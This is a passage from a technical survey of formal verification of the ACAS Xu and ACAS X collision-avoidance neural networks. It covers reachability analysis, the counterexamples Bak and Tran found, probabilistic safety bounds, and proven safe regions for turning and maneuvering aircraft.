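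Proof certificates address errors in the verifier. For the claim that two neurons never output 1.5, a certificate would list the two cases and the inequalities that contradict each other in each, such as $y = x$, $x \le 1$ and $y \ge 1.5$, which together imply $1.5 \le 1$. A small separate program can check that the cases cover every possibility and that each contradiction holds, without relying on the search that found them. KeYmaera X similarly uses a small core to check every step of its proofs.

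Katz and colleagues named such certificates as future work in 2017. By 2025 NeuralSAT's developers had published a method to generate and check them, and Kaulen and colleagues mention requiring them from all competitors as a longer-term goal. However, a certificate for a proof in real arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the result holds when a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

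### A correct output and a safe flight

Even if all these problems were solved and all ten properties held on the hardware in the aircraft, the aircraft could still collide, because none of the properties covers what happens after the advisory.

Property 3 is the clearest case, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks. The intruder is at most 1,800 ft away, and the aircraft close at 1,940 ft/s or more. They are within 500 ft of each other after less than 0.7 seconds and meet after 0.93. If the ownship begins a strong turn at once, with no delay at all, its sideways displacement by then is about

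$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 980 \cdot 0.052 \cdot 0.93^2 \approx 22 \text{ ft},$$

where 0.052 is 3 degrees in radians. If both aircraft are level at the same altitude, an NMAC is certain whatever the network advises. In property 5 the intruder is no more than 400 ft away, so it is already inside the horizontal limit of an NMAC before the network is even asked.

These properties are reasonable requirements, since a network that reports no conflict in such situations is surely defective. But they test whether it recognizes danger and reveal little about whether it acts in time. Any turn also satisfies Property 3, including one toward the intruder. A system that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy it in every state, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

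Property 3 doesn't even guarantee that the complete system alerts. ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states, and like interpolation between cut-points, this can favor an advisory that isn't the best in any of them. If strong left scores best in one state and strong right in another, COC may still have the best average. The system then reports no conflict, although property 3 holds in both states. Properties that specify a single best advisory, such as 5, 9 and 10, still hold after averaging as long as all the possible states lie in the property's region and belong to the same network. The online costs can change the result in either case.

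Checking that the networks agree with the table would not catch the table's own mistakes, because a perfect copy would reproduce them. Katz and colleagues judged the violation of property 8 by this kind of check, and retraining would make the network match the table again. But the airliner table advised "do not climb" in an encounter that would have been harmless without an advisory. A network trained on that table would learn to give the same advisory, because its loss function would penalize any other choice. Nobody had compared the ACAS Xu table with proven safe regions, as had been done for the airliner table, and the regions of Jeannin and colleagues could not have been used for turns because they cover only climbs and descents. A test for agreement would also count the simulated encounter in which the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table as an error, although the earlier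 alert prevented an NMAC.

The competition has the same limit. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate contest for closed-loop properties, in which a network controls a moving system, and describe VNN-COMP as its open-loop counterpart. Katz and colleagues had already proposed combining Reluplex with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. That requires a model of how both aircraft move between advisories.

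## 2019 to 2022: Checking the networks together with the aircraft's motion

Researchers at Stanford put VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, their open-source imitations of early ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, in a loop with a model of the aircraft's motion. Two other teams did the same with the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks that Reluplex had examined. Most of these studies checked whether an NMAC can happen, while the last one bounded its probability.

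### Moving whole sets of states

A simulation follows one encounter at a time. *Reachability analysis* follows infinitely many at once. It divides the possible states into cells and repeats three steps for every second of flight:

1. For each cell the aircraft could be in, use a network verifier to find every advisory the network gives anywhere in that cell.
2. For each of these advisories, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later.
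3. Mark every cell that this region touches as reachable.

If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, then no NMAC can ever happen in the model. (Papers on neural networks also use "reachability" for the first step alone. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, computes the range of scores that the ACAS Xu networks can output for a set of inputs, with no aircraft motion.)

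The third step makes the method workable, but it also adds states that no aircraft can reach. Suppose two aircraft are between 300 and 400 ft apart vertically, and the gap shrinks by 10 ft per second. With cells 100 ft high, the analysis goes as follows:

| Seconds | True separation | Cells marked, 100 ft high | Lowest edge with 25-ft cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 to 400 ft | 300 to 400 ft | 300 ft |
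| 1 | 290 to 390 ft | 200 to 400 ft | 275 ft |
| 2 | 280 to 380 ft | 100 to 400 ft | 250 ft |
| 3 | 270 to 370 ft | 0 to 400 ft | 225 ft |

After one second the true range dips 10 ft into the next cell, so the analysis marks that whole cell, including the states at its bottom. One second later it moves those states down too. After three seconds it reports a possible NMAC, although the aircraft are never less than 270 ft apart. Smaller cells postpone the false alarm, but there are more of them to check.

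The first step adds its own errors because, in a cell on the border between "climb" and "descend", the analysis assumes that either advisory can come at any point. It may then find a path on which the two alternate every second, although no real flight would receive that sequence. The model is therefore safe if the analysis finds no NMAC, but an NMAC that it does find may not be real.

### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

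In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) computed tables for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS with the same kind of MDP that produced the ACAS X tables, then trained small networks to imitate the new tables. The nine VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory, agree with their table 94.9% of the time, and the 40 HorizontalCAS networks agree with theirs 97.9% of the time.

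For VerticalCAS, the intruder flies level, and the analysis uses 653,600 cells, smallest where the aircraft are close in altitude. A verifier called ReluVal needed five and a half hours of processor time to find the possible advisories in every cell. The ownship's pilot responds at once. After an ordinary advisory to climb, the vertical acceleration is 12.2 ft/s², give or take a tolerance $\delta$. Under COC it is anywhere between $-(3+\delta)$ and $3+\delta$. Julian and Kochenderfer then raised $\delta$ until the proof failed:

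| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Acceleration after "climb" (ft/s²) | Smallest separation when horizontal separation is lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 390 ft | Safe |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | 200 ft | Safe |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 ft | Safe |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 ft | Not proved |

The guarantee has no time limit. An intruder could stay above or below the ownship at the same speed, so the aircraft may need to stay vertically separated indefinitely. With $\delta = 0$, the set of reachable cells stops changing 29 seconds after the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and it contains no NMAC.

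A tolerance of 5 ft/s² is generous, because it makes the ranges for all advisories except COC at least as wide as those in the MDP behind the table. The assumption about the intruder is much less generous, because the proof requires it to fly level, while the MDP let it accelerate by up to an eighth of g.

The proof also failed when the pilot responded late. Julian and Kochenderfer modeled a delay of three seconds by letting the pilot follow any of the last three advisories, and many NMACs became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship climbs past the intruder, so the network reverses to a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the proof. The ACAS X developers had put the same rule into their table years earlier.

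HorizontalCAS was harder to analyze because turning makes the equations of motion nonlinear. Describing the intruder by distance and direction also gave very loose regions, so the team trained networks that take the intruder's $x$ and $y$ coordinates instead. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart once vertical separation is lost, assuming an ownship at 200 ft/s, a straight-flying intruder at 185 ft/s and exact turn rates.

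Even slightly looser bounds on the turn rates made an NMAC reachable, so Julian and Kochenderfer recomputed the table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. These networks alert more often. The proof holds for them if both aircraft's turn rates deviate by up to 0.2 degrees per second, which is less than the 1 degree per second the MDP allows the intruder.

Two other attempts failed. In the first, with position errors of up to 5% of the distance, many cells could receive both "strong left" and "strong right" whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. In the second, both aircraft flew at the same speed, and the analysis overestimated how close the intruder could get. Julian and Kochenderfer say their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that maneuvers at least as well as the ownship, because such an intruder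 could chase the ownship into an NMAC. The guarantee for an ownship at 200 ft/s and an intruder at 185 ft/s is therefore narrow, since a small drone will often meet aircraft faster than itself.

### Five prototype networks in continuous time

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this analysis checks the aircraft's positions only once per second and could miss an NMAC in between. The HorizontalCAS proof happens to hold anyway. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other by at most 385 ft in a second, so if they are 1,046 ft apart at two successive checks, they cannot have come closer than about 850 ft in the meantime.

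Clavière and colleagues closed the gap with a general method, computing boxes that contain the whole motion during each second. They followed only the states reachable from those in which an encounter can begin, instead of filling the entire state space with cells. They applied the method to the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and first detects the intruder when it is 8,000 ft away. The intruder flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s. An advisory takes effect one second after the measurements it is based on.

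The team divided the initial states into 198,764 boxes, covering every position on the 8,000-ft circle and every heading that leads into it. When a proof failed, they split the box into eight smaller ones and tried again, at most twice. After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. This share was around 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% for those approaching from other directions.

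Clavière and colleagues could not say whether the remaining 9.7% are dangerous or merely hard to analyze. Some of them certainly are dangerous, because no network could have reached 100% with these settings. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft draw level after 6.2 seconds. The first advisory takes effect after one second, so even an immediate strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only

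$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 700 \cdot 0.052 \cdot 5.2^2 \approx 490 \text{ ft},$$

which is an NMAC. A longer detection range would remove this case, but the analysis would then have to follow each box for longer, and overestimation would have more time to build up. Other closed-loop problems run into similar limits. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) notes that no tool had yet verified a standard benchmark in which a network docks a spacecraft.

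### Searching backward from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the prototype safe at every speed for which its designers had trained it. That means 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and up to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder, with encounters starting beyond 60,760 ft, the largest distance in the training data. They chose assumptions that favor the system:

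- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- The ownship flies straight under COC.
- The intruder flies straight, and neither aircraft changes speed.

A real system would face much worse conditions, but a failure here can't be explained by noise or slow pilots.

Their first idea was to round the state before passing it to the network. Positions, headings and speeds snap to a grid, and the network runs only at the center of each grid box. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table. Running it once gives its advisory for the whole box, so there is no need to bound its outputs, and the network adds no overestimation. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs.

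The second idea was to start from the end. Every NMAC has a last second, and before that a second-to-last. While the ownship turns at a constant rate $c$, its velocity components obey

$$v_x' = -c\,v_y, \qquad v_y' = c\,v_x.$$

These equations are linear, so one can undo a second of flight exactly with a single matrix multiplication. Given a set of states $S$ that the aircraft entered under a certain advisory, the search does the following:

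1. Compute the set $P$ of states one second earlier.
2. For each of the five advisories that could have been in force before that, run the corresponding network on every grid box that overlaps $P$.
3. Keep the parts of $P$ where the network really gives the advisory that leads to $S$, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from each remaining part.

A branch ends when no earlier state could have led to it. If a branch reaches a distance above 60,760 ft, the rounded system has a complete path from a valid starting state to an NMAC.

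The search covers all collision states at once. In the coarsest version, Bak and Tran divided them into 1,267,200 parts by the ownship's position and heading, the two speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout or lose their vertical separation only at the end. A path in the rounded system may not exist in the original, so they replayed each path they found from the same starting point with unrounded inputs. If no NMAC occurred, they halved the grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this process ends by either showing that the rounded system is safe or finding a real counterexample for the original networks.

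It ended with counterexamples, usually in less than a minute.

### A turn into the intruder's path

In the most troubling case, the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s (68 knots). The intruder is 61,462 ft away, behind the ownship and 15 degrees to the left of its tail. It flies at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) on a course 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's. The ownship has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from it. If both aircraft kept their course and speed, the intruder would cross well behind the ownship and pass about 4,260 ft to the ownship's right.

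The trace, computed with the original networks, runs as follows:

| Time | Distance | Advisory | Ownship has turned right by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | COC | 0° |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | Weak right | 0° |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | Strong right | 70.5° |
| 58 s | 3,418 ft | Weak right | 82.5° |
| 60 s | 1,299 ft | Strong right | 85.5° |
| 61 s | 254 ft | NMAC | 88.5° |

For 54 seconds the networks turn the ownship back toward the line it had cleared, and it reaches that line just as the intruder does. This would have counted as an induced NMAC in the earlier simulations. Bak and Tran point out that a risk ratio can hide such a case, because a system that prevents many collisions still scores well even if it causes a few.

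In another counterexample, the intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 ft/s, and the ownship flies at 140 ft/s. The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still end up 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, or an additional advisory not to turn. The second suggestion looks more promising, because there was already enough time to avoid the intruder. Flying straight would have kept the aircraft about 490 ft apart, just inside the limit, and a strong right turn of 30 degrees followed by straight flight would have kept them about 1,300 ft apart. Instead, the networks kept advising right turns until the ownship had turned by 102 degrees.

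Such encounters are rare. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, drawing all speeds and directions with equal probability. On average, a batch with both aircraft at the same altitude contained 17 NMACs, and a batch in which they lost vertical separation during the encounter contained 0.07. Nearly all of these NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Over 100 batches at the same altitude, random simulation never produced an NMAC with the ownship faster than 452 ft/s, while the backward search found one at 882 ft/s. This rarity is compatible with the earlier simulations, in which the final networks had about as many NMACs as their table.

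### Rounding, network or table

The NMACs probably result from the policy that the networks encode. Rounding doesn't explain them, since they also occur without it, and the idealized motion is unlikely to be the cause because every simplification makes the task easier. The fault in the policy may have arisen when the table was compressed into networks, or it may already have been in the table.

The title attributes the problem to the compression, but Bak and Tran did not run the original table on these encounters, so their experiments cannot show whether the compression introduced the problem or the table already had it. One counterexample suggests that the networks are at fault. It lasts 159 seconds, and shortly before the end the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right as the direction to the intruder passes straight behind the ownship and the angle $\theta$ switches from −180 to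 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause. A table computed from the motion of the aircraft should have matching scores at both ends.

However, the same switch occurs in the tail chase after about 17 seconds, and the advisory stays at weak right throughout. That turn could come from the table, whose optimizer planned for aircraft that move at random, not for an intruder certain to fly straight. Running the table on the published starting states would show whether the behavior comes from the table in each case.

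The loop also lacked two parts of the complete ACAS Xu, the online costs and the averaging over possible states. Either could have changed an advisory, for better or worse. Bak and Tran's result concerns an early prototype whose networks alone determine every advisory, and they make no claim about any version in service.

Even if the table were sound, the networks would still have to agree with it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ensure this for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS by storing a small table of corrections alongside the network. They run the network at every grid point and record the correct advisory wherever the network's is wrong. In flight, the system uses the recorded advisory at those points. In their best designs, the network is right at at least 97% of the points, and the network and corrections together are smaller than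 the full table by a factor of nearly 1,000 for HorizontalCAS and more than 10 for VerticalCAS.

This guarantees agreement with the table at the grid points, including any errors there, but does not account for the aircraft's motion. Christensen and colleagues also set both aircraft in HorizontalCAS to 200 ft/s, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not complete their proof for equal speeds.

### What Bak and Tran could prove

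Since most failures involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried again with a fast one. They proved the rounded system safe for an ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and an intruder at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s, checking 3.7 million parts in 32 minutes. For an ownship at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they again found a counterexample in the original networks, in which the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation, 1.5 ft inside the limit.

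So the guarantee begins at 592 knots, which is faster than airliners normally cruise and far faster than most drones can fly. It also applies only to the rounded system, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding in the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that doing so could make certification easier.

The objection about the time between checks matters more here than it did for HorizontalCAS. The search checks for NMACs only at whole seconds. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 ft/s, cross the 1,000-ft puck in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through an NMAC between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The counterexamples are still valid because each one contains an NMAC at a whole second.

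For comparison with HorizontalCAS, they also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s. The larger prototype networks, with rounded inputs, passed in about one minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with the 227 hours that Julian and Kochenderfer had needed. Rounding explains much of the difference. The forward analysis has to bound a network's outputs over every cell, but its result applies to the unmodified network and can allow for a range of accelerations and turn rates.

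### Bounding the probability instead

Both approaches treat an NMAC as either possible or impossible. Once pilots and intruders may accelerate within realistic limits, some combination of accelerations will usually produce an NMAC, however unlikely it is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore computed an upper bound on its probability. (The first author is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

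They used VerticalCAS networks that also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input. As before, a verifier lists the set $A_c$ of advisories that the network can give in a cell $c$. Each advisory $a$ has a few possible outcomes $i$ with probabilities $p_i$, one for each combination of accelerations by the two aircraft. From a whole cell, an outcome leads to a region that can touch several cells, $C_i(a)$. The bound $P$ then follows from

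$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c'),$$

with $P = 1$ for every cell that contains an NMAC. The calculation resembles the one by von Essen and Giannakopoulou, except for the two maxima. The outer one assumes the worst advisory the network might give in the cell, and the inner one assumes that each outcome leads to the worst cell it touches. Both can only raise the result, so the true probability in the model is never above $P$.

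They can raise it a great deal. In a test with the intruder descending steadily at 90 ft/s, the highest bound 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation depended heavily on the cells:

| Where the program splits cells | Number of cells | Bound on the probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the network could give several advisories | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also where the next cells differ by more than 0.1 in probability | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
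| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

A bound of 1.0 gives no information about safety. The networks and the aircraft are the same in every row, so the whole improvement to 0.0268 comes from removing overestimation.

For the full model, in which the intruder can have any vertical rate, the calculation took about 10 days and gave a bound of 0.0605. In the worst cell, the ownship descends at about 6,000 ft/min toward an intruder some 660 ft below it that is descending at about 4,700 ft/min. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Katz and colleagues expect that more computing time would lower these bounds. In the cases they plotted, the bound was slightly above the corresponding estimates for the original table and above the results of simulations. The method also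 helped them find an error in the limits they had used when generating the networks. They say this error would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

The 6% chance of an NMAC and the 0.015% in the simulations of the compressed ACAS Xu table measure different things. The 6% is an upper bound for the worst possible starting state, in an encounter where the aircraft are certain to come within 500 ft horizontally after 40 seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds another probability, that a randomly drawn input makes an ACAS Xu network violate one of the open-loop properties, and does not follow any aircraft over time.

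The bound rests on this model of how the aircraft accelerate each second:

| Aircraft | Accelerations and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Ownship, after an ordinary advisory to climb | g/3 upward (50%), g/2 upward (30%), g/3 downward (20%) |
| Ownship, after a strengthened advisory to climb | g/2.5 upward (50%), g/2 upward (30%), g/3 downward (20%) |
| Ownship, after COC | None (34%), g/3 upward (33%), g/3 downward (33%) |
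| Intruder | None, g/8 upward or g/8 downward (one third each) |

The ownship responds one second late, because it follows the previous advisory instead of the current one. Katz and colleagues describe the model as conservative, and the 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way makes it look so. But the model draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last. After an ordinary advisory to climb, the average is

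$$0.5 \cdot \tfrac{g}{3} + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{g}{2} - 0.2 \cdot \tfrac{g}{3} = \tfrac{g}{4},$$

exactly the acceleration of the standard TCAS pilot. Over several seconds the wrong moves mostly cancel out, and what is left is a prompt pilot with an unsteady hand.

Real pilots who go the wrong way may keep going, as the Tupolev's pilots did over Überlingen. In this model, the probability that a pilot accelerates the wrong way for even ten seconds in a row is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. To cover such pilots, the model would need another variable to record whether the pilot is complying, and the bound of 0.0605 would no longer apply.

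## 2019 to 2024: Proofs for maneuvering aircraft and for a network in the loop

Jeannin and colleagues proved their regions safe by assuming that neither aircraft turns and that the intruder holds its vertical speed. Later proofs relaxed both assumptions. Like the original proofs, they concern models of flight and contain no ACAS X table. In 2024, another team turned the original regions into a test for neural networks and applied it to the VerticalCAS networks.

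### Turning away from a hovering obstacle

Adler and Jeannin (2019), in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, derived a first safe region for turns like those ACAS Xu advises. In their model, the ownship flies at constant speed $v$, turns left with radius $R$ through an angle $\theta$ of less than 90 degrees, and then flies straight forever. The intruder hovers or is a fixed object.

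Put the center of the turn at the origin and let the ownship start at $(R, 0)$. An intruder at $(x, y)$ is safe from a circular buffer of radius $r_p$ under these conditions:

| Where the intruder is | Condition |
|---|---|
| Behind the starting point | $(x-R)^2 + y^2 > r_p^2$ |
| Alongside the turn | $x^2+y^2 < (R-r_p)^2$ or $x^2+y^2 > (R+r_p)^2$ |
| Beyond the turn | $\lvert x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta - R \rvert > r_p$ |

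At 200 ft/s, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second has a radius of about 3,820 ft. With a 500-ft buffer and a turn of 30 degrees, the ownship clears an intruder straight ahead if the two start more than 2,017 ft apart. A weak turn, at half the rate, needs 2,809 ft.

The arithmetic in KeYmaera X has no sines or cosines, so Adler and Jeannin added two variables for the sine and cosine of the current angle. The sine's rate of change is $v/R$ times the cosine, and the cosine's is $-v/R$ times the sine. These equations describe the turn exactly.

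They proved the implicit form of the region in KeYmaera X. For the explicit form in the table they had a geometric argument, and the formal proof was still in progress. (As printed, the two forms differ on the boundary. The implicit form accepts an intruder exactly $r_p$ from the path, and the explicit form rejects it.)

The region cannot yet be used to test ACAS Xu. A turning ownship does not fly a circle relative to a moving intruder, so the formulas don't apply to ordinary encounters. ACAS Xu also advises a turn rate without specifying when the turn will end, but the region depends on the final angle, and the model does not include a reaction delay. Adler and Jeannin proposed a safeable region to address the last two problems. It would allow some uncertainty about the ownship's path at first, and then assume the sharpest possible turn in either direction.

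### Generating regions by computer

Each new maneuver needs its own list of cases. Deriving such a list and proving it correct in a theorem prover takes hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022). Their program produces the explicit region for a convex polygon that moves without rotating along a known path in the plane, where the path is made of several pieces.

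Take a rectangle of half-width $w$ and half-height $h$. It moves down along $y = -2x$ until $x = 5$, and then up along $y = x - 15$. On the way down, its lower left and upper right corners trace the edges of the strip it sweeps. On the way up, the upper left and lower right corners do, and the strip is

$$x - w - h - 15 \;\le\; y \;\le\; x + w + h - 15.$$

These are the *active corners*, and they depend on the direction of the path. They change at the path's lowest point, where the strips between them miss a triangle just above the rectangle's bottom side. An obstacle in that triangle would be hit, so the method adds the whole polygon at every point where the active corners change. Jeannin and colleagues had followed the puck's corners in the same way by hand.

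Kheterpal and colleagues compared the program with a general algorithm for quantifier elimination:

| Problem | General algorithm | Active corners |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle on a parabola and a line, as for ACAS X climbs | Comparable when all values are numbers, slower as more become symbols; uses less memory | Finishes |
| Hexagon on an arc and a line, as for turns | Finishes only if every value is a number; otherwise takes over 50 GB | Under a minute, under 25 MB |
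| Arcs joined by straight lines | Never finishes | Finishes except for a hexagon with symbolic dimensions |

The hexagon replaces the circular buffer of Adler and Jeannin. A proof for the hexagon covers the circle only if the hexagon encloses it. The corners of a regular hexagon around a circle of radius 500 ft are 577 ft from the center, so the resulting region rejects a few safe positions.

The 2022 paper proved the method correct by hand, but its Python implementation could still contain errors. Kheterpal and Jeannin (2022) reported work in progress on a version that produces, for each region, a proof that the theorem prover PVS can check. Kheterpal et al. (2026) continues this work for robots, where treating the moving object as a point is unrealistic.

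### The intruder as an opponent

All of this still requires knowing the path in advance. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped that requirement for the intruder in 2022 by treating the encounter as a *hybrid game*, a hybrid program in which two players make the choices. Their models concern the 16 vertical advisories of ACAS X. A round of the version with vertical maneuvers works as follows:

1. The system keeps the current advisory or issues a new one that passes the safe-region test.
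2. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration within the aircraft's limits.
3. The intruder picks its own acceleration within a limit $c$, and both aircraft fly for some time.
4. The intruder may change its acceleration any number of times before the next round begins.

The pilot has to choose without knowing what the intruder will do. This matches ACAS X, which tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

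A *winning strategy* is a rule by which the ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration in each state so that no NMAC occurs, whatever the intruder does. The theorems state that such a strategy exists if the encounter starts in the safe region. The opponent chooses the advisory, so the result covers every advisory that passes the test, not just the best one.

Real intruders don't try to collide, but a confused crew can make the same movements as a hostile one. A strategy that avoids a collision under the worst movements also works under all the others.

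The game makes the intruder more powerful, but it also requires more of the ownship's pilot. The 2015 theorem covers *every* pilot who follows the advisory at a quarter of g or more, while the 2022 theorems guarantee only that *some* way of flying avoids the NMAC. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that it would be false to claim this for every way of flying, because a pilot who pays no attention can still collide. The 2022 result is therefore not simply an extension of the 2015 one.

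### What the intruder may do

Seven models cover different combinations of intruder behavior and safety condition. The team proved all of them in KeYmaera X, again using Mathematica for the arithmetic:

| Condition on the advisory | Intruder's freedom | Proof steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe forever | None | 163 | 18 s |
| Safe forever | Vertical acceleration | 196 | 35 s |
| Safe forever | Closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
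| Safe for a limited time | None | 540 | 112 s |
| Safe for a limited time | Vertical acceleration | 724 | 319 s |
| Safeable | None | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Safeable | Vertical acceleration | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

For vertical maneuvers, the strategy compensates for the intruder's worst-case acceleration. Suppose the advisory is to climb and a complying pilot normally accelerates at $a_{lo}$. The pilot instead accelerates at $a_{lo} + c$ until the ownship climbs fast enough relative to the intruder, and afterward at $c$. The intruder can accelerate at no more than $c$, so the relative acceleration is at least $a_{lo}$ in the first phase and never negative in the second. The old formula for the safe region uses only relative altitude and relative speed, so it remains valid unchanged.

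For horizontal maneuvers, the intruder can change the closing speed at any time to any value between zero and a maximum $v_{max}$. It can speed up, slow down or turn, but it cannot turn around and chase the ownship, because the closing speed never becomes negative. The new safe region requires the old condition to hold at every constant closing speed in this range. This also covers an intruder that keeps changing the closing speed, because the distance closed by any moment equals the distance that some constant speed in the range would have closed.

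No model lets the intruder maneuver vertically and horizontally at once. None contains a pilot delay either.

### The price of a freer intruder

The formula stays the same when the intruder can maneuver vertically, but the pilot must accelerate harder. If the intruder can accelerate at g/8, the pilot must pull 3g/8 instead of the usual g/4. For advisories that are safe forever, the pilot must then keep accelerating upward at g/8, in case the intruder is climbing too.

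In the earlier encounter, a level intruder is 16,000 ft ahead, the closing speed is 800 ft/s and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If the intruder never maneuvers, the ownship following this strategy is climbing at about 6,000 ft/min by the time the aircraft have passed. The safeable model is less extreme because it returns control to the ownship's pilot when the relative speed leaves the advised range, so the pilot can stop accelerating in between.

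The region does shrink if the ownship's performance stays fixed. Cleaveland and colleagues show the smaller regions in diagrams, without giving a figure for the loss. In the example, let the pilot respond at a quarter of g and then hold exactly 1,500 ft/min:

| Intruder | Climb is safe if the intruder starts |
|---|---|
| Stays level | less than 346 ft above the ownship |
| May accelerate at g/8 throughout | more than 479 ft below |

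By symmetry, descending is then safe only for an intruder more than 479 ft above. If the intruder starts between these altitudes, neither maneuver is provably safe, although the aircraft are still about 20 seconds apart. The worst case is severe, since an intruder that accelerates upward for those 20 seconds ends up climbing at about 5,000 ft/min, but a bound on acceleration alone does not rule this out.

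The intruder's freedom to maneuver horizontally affects a firm climb much less than it affects mild advisories. For the climb, if the intruder can raise the closing speed from 800 to 1,000 ft/s, it arrives four seconds earlier and the limit falls from 346 to 249 ft. In the straight-line model, the mild advisory "do not descend at more than 500 ft/min" is safe for a level intruder that starts more than 272 ft below. In the game, it is not safe for any level intruder ahead, whatever its altitude. The intruder can slow its approach until the ownship, descending at the permitted rate, reaches its altitude. The same applies to all six advisories that limit a climb or descent without forbidding it.

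With weaker assumptions, a proof has to cover more behavior, so in general fewer advisories pass the test or the pilot has to do more. If the assumptions are too weak, no advisory passes. Setting the limits $c$ and $v_{max}$ generously weakens the assumptions, so these limits have to come from data about real aircraft.

With the Boeing as the ownship, the new models allow for the Tupolev's change of vertical speed at Überlingen. But the strategy requires the ownship to accelerate vertically at more than a quarter of g (about 8 ft/s²), and the Boeing averaged less than 2 ft/s² as it moved toward its advised descent rate.

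### A follow-up advisory that exists

The game proofs also settle whether a safeable advisory always has an acceptable follow-up, which Jeannin and colleagues had left open. Cleaveland and colleagues made the existence of a follow-up advisory part of the region's definition and proved that the region is a loop invariant, so the system always has another advisory to issue.

As printed, however, the definition sets no limit on that advisory's vertical speed, while ACAS X can advise at most 2,500 ft/min. In the example with a correction after 5 seconds, strengthening the climb to 2,500 ft/min works for intruders up to 568 ft above the ownship. With no limit on the advised speed, strengthening works up to about 1,177 ft, but the ownship must keep accelerating until it climbs at more than 8,000 ft/min. The proof removes the logical gap but doesn't establish that one of the system's 16 advisories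 will be enough.

With a maneuvering intruder, the safeable model also requires

$$a_{up} > a_{lo} + 2c,$$

where $a_{up}$ is the upper limit on acceleration. The pilot has to allow for the intruder accelerating in either direction, which uses up $c$ at both ends of the permitted range. With the usual values of g/2 and g/4, $c$ has to be less than g/8. The MDP behind VerticalCAS lets the intruder accelerate at up to g/8, so even this modest behavior lies just outside the theorem.

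### From a proven envelope to a condition on a network

All these theorems concern an ideal system that tests each advisory before issuing it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to transfer such a theorem to a neural network that contains no test. The reduction has five steps:

1. **Start with a proven model.** It has the form $\phi \rightarrow [(\alpha_{ctrl};\, \alpha_{plant})^*]\,\psi$. Here $\alpha_{plant}$ is the motion, $\phi$ the starting condition and $\psi$ the absence of a collision. The *control envelope* $\alpha_{ctrl}$ permits a range of decisions and does not pick one.
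2. **Extract the rule for decisions.** ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula $\zeta_c$ about the current state and the controller's decision. If the formula is true, the envelope permits that decision.
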